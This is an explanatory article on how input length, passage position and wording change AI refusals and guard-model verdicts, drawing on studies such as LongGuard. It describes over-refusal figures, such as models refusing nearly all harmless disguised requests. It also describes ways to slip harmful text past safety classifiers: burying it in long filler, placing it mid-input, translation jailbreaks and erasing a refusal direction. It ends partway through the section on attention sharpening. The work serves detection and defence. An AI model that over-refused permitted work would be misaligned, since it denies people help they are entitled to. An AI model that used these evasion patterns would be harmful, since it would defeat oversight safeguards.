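# How the length and wording of a request change AI judgments of harm

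## What counts as a judgment of harm, and what "length" can mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware, and many also run separate software that screens conversations for dangerous content. Both methods require a program to decide whether a text is harmful. That decision should depend on what the text asks for or contains, but it also changes with features that have no obvious bearing on harm, such as the text's length, the position of the harmful part, and the formality of the language. Some of these changes let harmful requests through, and others block harmless ones.

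### Who does the judging

Observers infer a chat assistant's judgment of harm from whether it answers or refuses a request. A guard model is a separate classifier that only labels text as safe or unsafe, so that the operator can block unsafe text. Its input is a user's prompt, or a prompt together with the assistant's reply. In a safety evaluation, researchers send an assistant a few hundred harmful requests, and a safety judge grades each reply as harmful or not.

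One program can fill more than one of these roles. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, for example, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) graded replies with Llama Guard 2, which Meta released as a guard model.

Safety judges make mistakes, which carry over into the published figures about assistants. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and replies. The best judge, a general-purpose model with written grading instructions, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time. A simple rule that looks for stock refusal phrases agreed 56.0% of the time and called 64.2% of the harmless replies harmful.

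The choice of judge can determine the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. One type, which translates the request into a less common language, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to phrase matching and 2.7% according to a model that graded how specific and convincing the answer was. The disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, but when the researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the three assistants, they found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

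### From tokens to a refusal

A language model reads tokens, units of text that average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The context length is how much text it receives. Studies report this length in tokens or words.

The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Attention carries information from one token to another. At each position, the model scores the tokens up to that point, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes in information from each token in proportion to its weight. A guard model's label depends on the activations at the last token of its input, so the weights there show how much information that token takes from a harmful passage and how much from the surrounding text. Because the weights sum to 1, any weight on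 added text leaves less for the rest.

Activations also contain a signal that tracks refusal. Arditi and colleagues looked for it in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

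The result, r, is the refusal direction, and the strength of the signal is how far a prompt's activations extend along r. When the researchers erased this component, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added r, the models refused harmless requests; for example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

The strength of such a signal also predicts refusal in unmodified models. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, built a similar direction for each of eight models by comparing prompts that ended in a harm-related word with the same prompts ending in a neutral one. They then inserted single words into other prompts. Words that moved a model further along its direction tended to raise refusals more, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.77 across the models (0 means no relation, and 1 means the two rankings match exactly).

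*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea of a single direction. The study computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime-related requests and of questions too vague to answer, and found that they pointed different ways. Yet shifting a model's activations along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. These directions seem to reflect readiness to refuse more than recognition of harm.

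Recognition of harm appears to have its own direction in a model's internal activations, separate from the one for refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier experiments in which a jailbreak suppressed refusal even though models still represented the request as harmful internally. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model, where the two directions were close to perpendicular. A longer or reworded request could therefore avoid refusal either because the assistant fails to recognize the harm or because it recognizes the harm and answers anyway.

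### Counting the verdicts

Suppose an assistant and a guard model each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, first a short version of each and then a long version that asks for the same thing. The numbers are invented.

| Out of 100 requests | Short form | Long form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, assistant refuses | 80 | 90 |
| Harmful, assistant gives a harmful answer | 15 | 6 |
| Harmless, assistant refuses | 10 | 60 |
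| Harmful, guard model labels unsafe | 85 | 50 |
| Harmless, guard model labels unsafe | 5 | 4 |

The refusal rate is the fraction of requests that the assistant declines, here 80% of the short harmful requests. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the fraction of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, here 15%. The two rates do not add up to 100% because five replies neither refused nor gave anything harmful. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) also notes that, under its own labels, a reply that does not refuse has not necessarily complied.

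Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, and the assistant does this for 10% of harmless requests here. The guard model's unsafe recall is the fraction of truly unsafe texts that it labels unsafe (85%), and its false alarms are the harmless texts that it labels unsafe (5% of harmless texts). The harm gap is the refusal or block rate on harmful items minus the rate on comparable harmless ones. In the short form, the gap is 80 − 10 = 70 points for the assistant and 85 − 5 = 80 points for the guard model.

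With the long form, the assistant refuses more requests but is worse at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. Refusals of harmful requests (the first row) rise from 80% to 90%, which on its own would suggest that the long form makes the assistant safer, but the harm gap shrinks from 70 points to 30. A system that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests and a harm gap of zero.

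A study's test set determines whether it can report a harm gap. HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images, but no harmless ones. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful behaviours with a harmless one on the same topic. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe one-sentence prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

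In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a real case more extreme than the invented one. They gave four open models the JailbreakBench pairs in plain text and in a disguised written form. Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests in plain text and 99% in disguise, but its refusals of the harmless ones rose from 10% to 99%, so its harm gap fell from 82 points to zero. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests and kept a gap of 61 points. A test that used only harmful requests would have rated these two models nearly alike.

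Chance limits the reliability of all these figures, because most assistants pick their words partly at random. The noise floor is how often a verdict changes when the same input is judged again, and it can be high. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with the same wording and ordinary settings. For half of the requests, the model grader counted at least one reply as harmful. Repeated tries also inflate success rates. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is about 60% for p = 1% and K = 90. A comparison between short and long requests therefore means little if one side had more tries.

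### What changes when a request gets longer

Total length is the obvious change, but adding text usually alters other things with it. One is the harmful share, the fraction of the input that its harmful part takes up:

s = harmful words / all words

A 50-word harmful passage makes up 20% of a 250-word input and about 0.16% of a 32,000-word one. The passage may appear at the start, middle or end of the input, and the added text may be on the same subject or an unrelated one. People who expand a request usually also change its wording.

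Experiments can vary some of these separately. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed labelled passages inside neutral Wikipedia text, either random or related to the passage, at eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 words and at five positions. In a comparison set, they repeated a harmful passage until it filled the whole input, so length grew while the harmful share, s, stayed at 1. By comparing the two sets, they attributed most of the drop in guard models' unsafe recall on long inputs to the shrinking share. Length can also affect judgments if a classifier has learned from its training data to treat length itself as a cue.

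Surface form is how someone words a request (its grammar, language, length and register), as opposed to what they ask for. Register is the style of language that suits a setting, such as academic, casual or literary. Wording can change with hardly any change in length. *Which Words a Model Fears* reports that, in eight models, swapping one ordinary word for a synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points on harmless requests that the models had tended to refuse. A study that compares a terse request with a long, polite one is therefore testing at least two things, length and wording.

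Padding is added text that does not change what someone is asking, but much of what people add to a request does change it. XSTest includes questions about violence or theft that are safe because a few extra words place them in a video game or a sport. Those words make a refusal wrong where it might otherwise be right. The original Llama 2, with its default instructions, still fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts of this type. Context can also make the help more dangerous, as it does in the 100 HarmBench behaviours where the request comes with background material, such as a profile of the person a misleading message is meant to persuade.

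So a changed verdict is sometimes correct, and a study that counts every change as an error will overstate the problem. The hard cases are claims about purpose. A video-game setting changes what a useful answer would contain. A claim that the request is for research may be true and relevant, but anyone can type it, and the answer would be just as dangerous if misused.

### The early correlations

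The idea that length itself defeats safeguards goes back to prompts that people shared online in ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreak prompts, mostly by using the tags users had given them. The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of the regular ones.

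The two groups had different purposes, and their average lengths don't show which prompts worked. Stronger safeguards may also have led people to write longer jailbreak prompts, which were longest in June, September and November 2023, months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Longer prompts also tended to combine more tactics. One widely shared family that combined several averaged 934 tokens, against 426 for the earliest and simplest family.

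Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) came closer to the question in *Don't Listen To Me*, because they measured whether jailbreaks succeeded. They combined 448 jailbreak prompts with 161 harmful questions, and human annotators scored the replies from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed answer). For ChatGPT, prompt length correlated at 0.218 with the harm score, which took the worst of five replies to each question, and at 0.207 with the success rate. Both correlations were statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that longer and more complex prompts could help a jailbreak. The relation is weak, however, since length accounts for under 5% of the variation in harm scores (0.218 squared).

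It also does not isolate length. Prompts that gave the request an innocent pretext averaged 47 tokens and a harm score of 0.71 across the three models tested, while prompts that mixed several tactics averaged 397 tokens and scored 0.95. The choice of tactic could explain both the extra words and the extra harm. The sample also left out prompts that forum users had voted down, which removes failures unevenly and can bias a correlation in either direction. Yu and colleagues' follow-up on one very effective prompt suggests that content matters more than length. Deleting certain statements from it cut the success rate by almost half, whereas condensing them reduced it much less.

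*D-REX* (2025), a benchmark for deceptive reasoning, found that more jailbreaks succeeded against models that wrote longer reasoning before answering. Within any one model, longer reasoning did not consistently lead to more successful jailbreaks, so the pattern probably came from other differences between the models. *Overflip* (2026) found no significant correlation between the length of 100 malicious prompts and the number of guard models they got past (r = −0.08), but every prompt was under 500 characters, so the range of lengths may have been too narrow to show an effect.

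## How harmful text gets lost in a long input

A guard model that flags a harmful paragraph on its own can miss the same paragraph inside a long document. In LongGuard, Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens and looked for the cause inside the models. They took passages with known labels from 17 existing safety benchmarks. Some were user prompts, and others were assistant replies with the prompts that led to them. For the surrounding text, or filler, they sampled 500,000 English Wikipedia articles and cut them into chunks of at most 2,048 characters. They removed any chunk that at least one of several guard models labelled unsafe, so that the inserted passage would be the only harmful part of an input.

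The finished benchmark has 17,600 inputs with an unsafe passage and 12,800 with a safe one. The researchers used it to test 13 guard models in 15 configurations. Two of the models have a middle label, "controversial", so each was tested in a strict configuration that treats this label as unsafe and a loose one that treats it as safe.

### Missed harm and unreadable verdicts

Mean unsafe recall fell from 73.1% to 23.0% as inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words. The table gives unsafe recall, in percent, for five of the guards and for the average.

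| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Mean of 15 configurations | 73.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 |

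Detection fell sharply, but false alarms stayed roughly constant. Safe recall, the fraction of safe texts that a guard labels safe, hardly changed. The paper's text reports a mean fall of 1.3 points, while its results for the individual guards average to a rise of 1.3 points. In those individual results, the average harm gap shrank from about 60 points to 11.

The guards differed widely. Detection by WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, with most of the drop between 1,024 and 4,096 words. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, still detected half of the unsafe passages at the longest length. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before it answers, lost only 15 points. Reasoning alone does not explain that result, since two other guards that reason first lost 44 and 63 points.

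Part of WildGuard's collapse came from unreadable outputs. Guard models write their labels as text, and on long inputs some guards wrote something that the evaluation software could not read as a label. Chen and colleagues counted each of these outputs as wrong, which meant a miss if the passage was unsafe and a false alarm if it was safe. At 32,768 words, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable, and nearly all the rest were "safe". An operator who blocked every input with an unreadable verdict would have stopped more harmful texts than the 0.1% suggests, but also many harmless ones.

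Unreadable outputs also distort the average for safe recall. Safe recall fell only in the four configurations with the most unreadable outputs (6.5% to 39.7%) and rose by 2.6 to 16.7 points in the other 11. Guards that kept producing proper labels became more likely to label both harmful and harmless texts "safe".

Some of the longest inputs exceed a guard's context length, the amount of text it can process at once. ShieldGemma is built on Google's general model Gemma 2, which has a context length of 8,192 tokens (*Gemma 2*, 2024). An input of 16,384 words cannot fit, and ShieldGemma detected nothing at that length. But its recall had already dropped from 41.5% to 6.7% at 4,096 words, which should fit, so context length cannot fully explain the drop.

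### Position and topic

Where a harmful passage appeared mattered more as inputs grew. Guards detected a passage at the very start or end of the input more often than one placed a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. For user prompts, this advantage rose from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 points at 16,384. For assistant replies, it rose from 0.1 to 17.9 points. In replies, guards detected passages at the start most often at every length, but on longer inputs they detected those at the end no more often than those in the middle. Recall for passages at the very end of prompts also fell sharply, from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768.

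The topic of the filler had a small effect. At all eight lengths, guards detected more unsafe passages in related Wikipedia text than in random text, by 1.7 to 4.5 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the passage's subject active in the model, while unrelated text draws attention away.

A study of retrieved documents found a slight tendency the other way. Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's request, and a guard may then see the documents too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia documents attached. The documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on requests and 8.4% of verdicts on replies. Of the changed verdicts on requests, 72% went from correct to wrong. Relevant documents changed more verdicts than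 random ones for three of the five guards on requests and for four of the five on replies. The differences were modest in both studies, so topic probably has only a small effect, whose direction depends on the guard and the format.

She and colleagues also found that a single document caused most of the changed verdicts and that adding up to nine more caused few extra ones. They concluded that length was unlikely to be the main cause. The number of changed verdicts can stay about the same while more of the changes are for the worse, which may be why this conclusion seems to conflict with LongGuard's steady decline. For Llama Guard 4, 55% of the changes were for the worse with one document, so new misses and new detections nearly cancelled out. With ten documents the share was 95%, so almost every change was a new miss.

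On 1,569 harmless requests, by contrast, most changes corrected a false alarm, and on average only a third were for the worse. Harmless documents made the guards more likely to judge a request "safe", whether or not it was harmful, which matches the drift in 11 of LongGuard's configurations.

### Smaller share or greater length

In LongGuard's main benchmark, longer inputs also contain a smaller share of harmful text. To separate the effect of length from that of harmful share, Chen and colleagues used a comparison set of 8,800 inputs filled entirely with repeats of an unsafe passage. Recall on these inputs fell 17.9 points, from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768. On the ordinary inputs in the same comparison, it fell 50.9 points, from 76.0% to 25.1%.

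If the two effects simply add up, length accounts for about a third of the loss, and the harmful passage's shrinking share of the input accounts for the rest. This split is a rough estimate. The control may understate the effect of length because repetition gives a guard hundreds of chances to detect the passage. But such repetitive text is also unlike most of a guard's training data, which could lower recall for reasons unrelated to length.

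Recall on the ordinary inputs also closely tracked how much of the input was harmful. When the harmful passage made up at least half of the input, the guards detected 73.7% of unsafe prompts and 83.5% of unsafe replies. When it made up less than 0.5%, they detected 31.7% and 33.6%.

Researchers disagree about whether length alone hurts model performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve every relevant fact. One experiment hid the added text from the model's attention but kept the gap it left in the token positions, so the text's only remaining effect was to increase the distance between the other tokens.

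Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated this procedure and argued that hiding the filler causes much of the drop in accuracy. Liu asked small open models for a four-digit code that appeared once in the input. At 32,000 tokens, one model's accuracy fell by 46 points when the filler was hidden and did not fall when the same filler was visible. Accuracy did fall when the filler consisted of similar statements, some of which gave a different code for the same item. With that filler, it dropped to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

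Harmless filler did not reduce performance in Liu's lookup task, but plain encyclopedia text made most of LongGuard's guard models miss a harmful passage. This is probably because the tasks differ. Liu's question names the item to look up, which helps the model find the right sentence. A guard model gets a general instruction to judge the whole text, with nothing to direct it to a particular passage. Length may still matter in other tasks. Liu found that 4,096 tokens of blank space cut one model's score on a general-knowledge test from 59.1% to 36.0%.

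### From attention to verdict

A small calculation shows how added text can weaken the signal from a harmful passage. Suppose that an input of N tokens contains h harmful ones, and that each harmful token gets w times the weight of a filler token. The harmful tokens then hold this share of the attention:

a = hw / (hw + N − h)

If 100 harmful tokens each have ten times the attention weight of a filler token, they receive 87% of the attention in a 250-token input (1,000 / 1,150), but only 3% in a 32,768-token input (1,000 / 33,668). Their share falls because the longer input has 327 filler tokens for every harmful one. *AdaRoPE* (2026), a proposal for adapting models to longer inputs, calls this effect attention dilution.

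The model could only make up for this by scoring the harmful tokens much higher. The softmax function computes the weights by raising e to the power of each token's score and dividing each result by the total. A token with ten times the weight of another therefore has a score that is 2.3 higher (the natural logarithm of 10). To keep 87% of the attention on the harmful tokens in the long input, the difference would have to grow to 7.7. Attention sharpening, one of the repairs in the next section, widens such differences.

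The measured fall in attention is much smaller than the factor of 29 in this example. Chen and colleagues examined six of the guards, all of which can attend to the full input. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, and each head computes its own set of weights. The researchers took the weights at the last token of the input, where the guard produces its label, and averaged them over all heads and layers. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1.

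One reason is that the example ignores template tokens, the fixed instructions and markers that surround the text. *FocuSFT* (2026), which presents a method for training models on long inputs, describes how models use the first few tokens as "attention sinks", which absorb attention when nothing else is strongly relevant. If the template carried as much weight as 10,000 filler tokens, the harmful share of attention would fall from 9.0% to 2.3%, a factor of 3.9. This version is still too simple, because the template's share would also fall, from 90% to 23%, while in most of the guards it decreased only slightly. The example also assumes a single attention head, but models have many, and some concentrate on the harmful passage far more than others.

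The next step is from attention to the label. At the last token, a guard gives one score to its word for "unsafe" and another to its word for "safe". The difference is the margin:

margin = score(unsafe) − score(safe)

A guard labels an input "unsafe" when the margin is positive. On inputs with an unsafe passage, the margins of all six guards fell as the filler grew, and for several guards many margins dropped below zero.

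In the repeated-passage control, attention on the passage was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, and most guards' margins held steady or rose. Recall still fell by an average of 17.9 points across the guards tested, probably for other reasons, such as unreadable outputs or inputs that exceed a guard's context window.

Attention, margin and recall might fall together only because all three depend on length. To check, the researchers averaged each measure for every guard at every length, which gave 48 data points, and computed partial correlations. These measure how closely two quantities move together after adjusting for a third, here the logarithm of length. The partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. Length therefore does not fully explain the pattern, though some other difference between the six guards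 might. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with a causal chain but do not claim to have proved one.

Liu found a similar link between attention and errors. In the code-finding task, attention on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the models lost, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. One model lost almost nothing until attention fell to a threshold of about 0.35, and then its losses rose steeply. If guards behave the same way, a moderate amount of filler might do little harm to one guard but push another past its threshold. That would fit the different lengths at which WildGuard and PolyGuard began to fail.

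#### Selective heads and two interventions

In each of the six guards, the 5% of heads that attended most to the harmful passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. To find heads that single out harmful text at every length, Chen and colleagues ranked heads by the ratio of their attention per harmful token to their attention per filler token. The heads that ranked highest across lengths were mostly in the middle and later layers.

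Safety training seems to strengthen these heads more than it creates them. The researchers compared each guard with the general model its developers started from. Largely the same heads attended most to the harmful passage in both models (rank correlations at 32,768 words were about 0.75 or higher), but the top 5% of heads accounted for 8 to 20 percentage points more of that attention in the guards.

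Two interventions tested the explanation more directly, on inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words. In the first, the researchers let the six guards attend only to the unsafe passage and the template, and recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they showed the guards an equal amount of random filler instead of the passage, recall fell to 24.0%, so the improvement did not come from having less text. The guards still labelled about a quarter of these inputs unsafe without seeing the unsafe passage, so some of their correct verdicts on long inputs may not have depended on it.

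In the second intervention, the researchers left the filler in place and multiplied the last token's attention to the unsafe passage by 2, 4 or 8, only in the selective heads. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The selective heads therefore contribute to the verdict, but the gain is small compared with the 22 points gained by hiding the filler. Most of the loss must involve other heads, or earlier positions in the text from which the last token gathers information.

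### Finding harmful sentences in a list

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three general chat models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. This task shows which harmful sentences a model finds, whereas a guard model gives one verdict on a whole text. It does not test whether an assistant refuses a harmful request with padding around it, which a later section covers.

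The sentences came from three collections of online comments, one each for hate speech, offensive language and toxicity. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of them. The researchers built 128 random lists for each setting. They also gave two of the models lists of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens and found the same patterns.

In the baseline test, the models received one sentence at a time. They missed few harmful sentences but raised many false alarms. Llama 3, for example, flagged 98% of the toxic comments, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic. When the sentences came in lists, the models flagged fewer of them, and the number they flagged was close to the true number of harmful sentences. But they often flagged the wrong ones, and they caught a smaller share of the harmful sentences than in the baseline test.

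#### Harmful share

As the harmful share of the content rose from 5% to 50%, the models found a growing fraction of the harmful sentences (recall), and a growing fraction of the sentences they flagged were harmful (precision). The abstract's claim that performance peaks when about a quarter of the content is harmful holds only for macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall for one class, and macro-F1 averages the scores for the harmful and harmless classes. At a share of 50%, the models flagged more harmless sentences by mistake, which lowered the score for the harmless class and cancelled out the gains on the harmful one.

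The rise in precision is partly arithmetic. If a model always flags 70% of harmful sentences and 20% of harmless ones, 16% of its flags are correct when 5% of the sentences are harmful, and 78% are correct when half are. Recall does not automatically depend on the harmful share in this way, so it is better evidence that the models themselves respond to how common the harm is.

A second experiment kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Recall fell for all three models as the lists grew. As in LongGuard, the same harmful text was harder to detect among more harmless text. But the experiment had no counterpart to the repeated-passage control, so it doesn't show whether recall fell because harmful sentences made up a smaller share of the list or because the list was longer.

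#### Position and explicitness

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested the effect of position with 1,500-token lists in which a quarter of the sentences were harmful, placing those sentences in the first, middle or last third. The models generally did best when the harmful sentences came first and worst when they came last, although Mistral did slightly better with the middle third on two of the three collections. In LongGuard, a passage at the very end of a prompt was easier to detect than one in the middle. Models in both studies detected harmful text well at the start, but the effect of placing it at the end seems to depend on the task.

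The models also found explicit harm, such as slurs and open insults, more reliably than implicit harm, which a reader has to infer. Much of this difference exists even without surrounding text. When shown single sentences from a balanced sample, Qwen2.5 detected 87% of the explicitly offensive ones and 59% of the implicitly offensive ones. The researchers compared the two types of harm in lists of only one length, so their results do not show whether detection of implicit harm drops faster as a text gets longer.

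### How artificial mixtures limit the results

Both studies mix harmful and harmless text that is unrelated or at most shares a topic. Ghorbanpour and Fraser acknowledge that their lists lack natural coherence, and suggest that this may make the task easier because the models do not have to track harmful content through continuous text. A harmful passage in the middle of an encyclopedia article is just as unnatural, and guards might fail on it for reasons that would not arise in real documents.

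To answer part of this objection, Chen and colleagues placed 800 of their passages in real chat conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia text, and tested the same six guards. As length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, mean unsafe recall fell from 68.7% to 27.3% in conversations, from 83.7% to 49.0% in code and from 71.7% to 38.7% in Chinese text. The misses are therefore not limited to English encyclopedia articles. In all three cases, though, the passage still came from elsewhere and was unrelated to the text around it.

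Long harmful texts that people write may look quite different from LongGuard's. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) examined long prompts from Aegis 2.0, a public collection of prompts and replies with safety labels, and found signs of a harmful topic to about the same degree in the first, middle and last parts. The harmful share of such a prompt does not shrink as the prompt gets longer. LongGuard's figures apply better to a single harmful passage in an otherwise harmless text, such as one comment in a long discussion or one paragraph in a retrieved document.

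Guard models can also do well when harmful text is buried in a long input. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model from the software company ServiceNow whose training data included texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The developers tested it on 282 texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, such as incident reports and conversations, after inserting harmful material into some of them in a way that kept the text coherent. The guard detected 96% of the unsafe texts with 1% false alarms. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it detected 78% with no false alarms. The developers built this test themselves and reported no other guard's results on it, so the high score could reflect the longer training texts, an easier test, or both.

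## Cutting, splitting and re-weighting long inputs

Many guards cannot read a long document in one piece. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents two small guards for user prompts, gives the usual limit for guard models as 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. Prompt-injection detectors, which look for planted text meant to give an assistant new instructions, have similar limits. The fifteen that Zhuowen Liu (2026) tested in *Passing the Test You Trained On* accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens.

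When an input is too long for a guard, an operator can truncate it, split it into pieces and judge each one, or use a guard that can process the whole input. Guards that process everything at once tend to miss a harmful passage surrounded by harmless text, so researchers have also tried changing how much weight these guards give to different parts of the input.

### Truncation

Truncation takes the least compute, because the guard never processes more than its limit, but the guard has no information about the text the software removed. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that in a long conversation, cutting the end removes the newest messages, and cutting the start removes the context for them.

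In an audit of kNNGuard, a guard that needs no training of its own, Ronchetti measured how much a cut can remove. The guard compares a new text with 50 stored examples that the operator would allow and 50 that the operator would reject, and bases its verdict on the labels of the nearest ones. It does this in two branches. One compares a language model's activations at the last token of each text. The other compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a small separate model called MiniLM computes to represent a text's meaning. The guard uses the score from the more decisive branch, or blends the two scores if they are about equally decisive.

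The guard's embedding branch uses MiniLM, which reads only the first 256 tokens of an input. Ronchetti tested the guard on detecting harm and on checking whether an answer agrees with a source passage. In the answer-checking inputs, the question and answer come after the passage. The limit cut them off in 61% to 66% of inputs with 257 to 1,000 tokens and in all longer ones, so the embedding branch scored those inputs without the answer.

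Yet truncation does not explain why that branch failed at answer checking. It did little better than chance even on inputs short enough to avoid truncation, and a replacement model that reads up to 32,768 tokens did not help. Ronchetti concludes that embeddings are too coarse to show whether an answer contradicts a passage.

Truncation worsened harm detection only a little. Ronchetti measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a guard gives a random harmful text a higher risk score than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The truncated embedding branch scored 0.785 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. The harm in these prompts was not confined to one part, so it usually appeared in the first 256 tokens. A guard that reads only those tokens would always miss a single harmful paragraph on the last page of a report.

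### Comparing long texts with short examples

The activation branch reads the whole text, but length hurt its performance more. Its AUROC for harm fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on those over 1,000, averaged over two language models. Ronchetti gives two reasons. The first is that the stored examples were all short, and activations at the last token shift as a text gets longer, so a long text's activations differ from those of every example, regardless of its content. The second is that one set of activations has to represent thousands of tokens, which leaves little trace of a brief harmful statement.

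Ronchetti first tried storing a second set of examples, each longer than 512 tokens, and using it for any input over 256 tokens. On long prompts, this raised the activation branch from 0.554 to 0.722 and the combined guard from 0.721 to 0.886. It required no extra passes through the model and didn't change results on short prompts. Next, Ronchetti replaced MiniLM with the model that reads the whole prompt, and the combined score dropped to 0.828. Finally, the guard scored the text in 256-token steps and averaged the two highest scores. This raised the activation branch again, to 0.828, and the combined guard scored 0.853.

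The best combined result therefore came from the version that still truncated the text for its embeddings. MiniLM compared 256 tokens with at most 256 tokens, while its replacement had to compress texts of very different lengths into one embedding each. The advantage of truncating probably depends on the test set, where harm was visible from the start of the text.

*Semalith v1.4* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a classifier with 184 million parameters, which also compresses its input into a single list of numbers. It caught 17 of 94 HarmBench requests that come with background material, while Llama Guard 3, a model 44 times larger, caught 52. The developers say the classifier missed requests because the harmless-looking background made the whole input look harmless. The two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't establish that cause. As a fix, the developers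 propose judging the input in 256-token windows.

### Chunked detection

Chen and colleagues tested that kind of repair on six of LongGuard's guards. Their method, chunked detection, works in three steps:

1. Split the input into segments of W words that do not overlap, with W set to 64, 128, 256 or 512.
2. Have the guard judge each segment separately.
3. Label the whole input unsafe if the guard flags any segment.

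When a long document is split into chunks, a short harmful passage takes up much more of its chunk than it did of the whole document. For 32,768-word documents, splitting into 256-word chunks raised the guards' mean F1 score for the unsafe class from 40.2 to 78.1, and the other three chunk sizes did almost as well. For 256-word documents, where there is little to gain, splitting lowered the score by about one point.

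A fixed cut can also divide a harmful passage between two chunks. *HaloGuard 1.0* avoids this with overlapping windows. If each window starts half a window after the previous one, any passage shorter than half a window appears whole in at least one window. The guard then reads most of the text twice. With 4,096-token windows, a 10,000-token input takes about four passes. The developers intend the method mainly for background monitoring, not for checks that a user has to wait for.

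When a long input is split, harm that emerges only from several distant passages together may not be visible in any one piece, even if the pieces overlap. Splitting can hurt any judgment that depends on distant parts of a text. In Ronchetti's answer-checking task, scoring long inputs in steps lowered the activation branch's AUROC from 0.607 to 0.562, because most of the steps came before the answer.

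### Attention sharpening

The second repair in LongGuard leaves the input whole and changes how the guard distributes its attention. Chen and colleagues divided a head's scores for the tokens by a number τ, called the temperature, before the softmax step:

weight of token j = exp(z_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ), where z_j = (q · k_j) / √d

Here q is a list of numbers for the token that is gathering information, k_j is a list for the token it reads from, and d is the length of each list. The sum in the denominator covers all the tokens the head can attend to. Setting τ to 1 gives ordinary attention. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.7, which widen the differences between scores.

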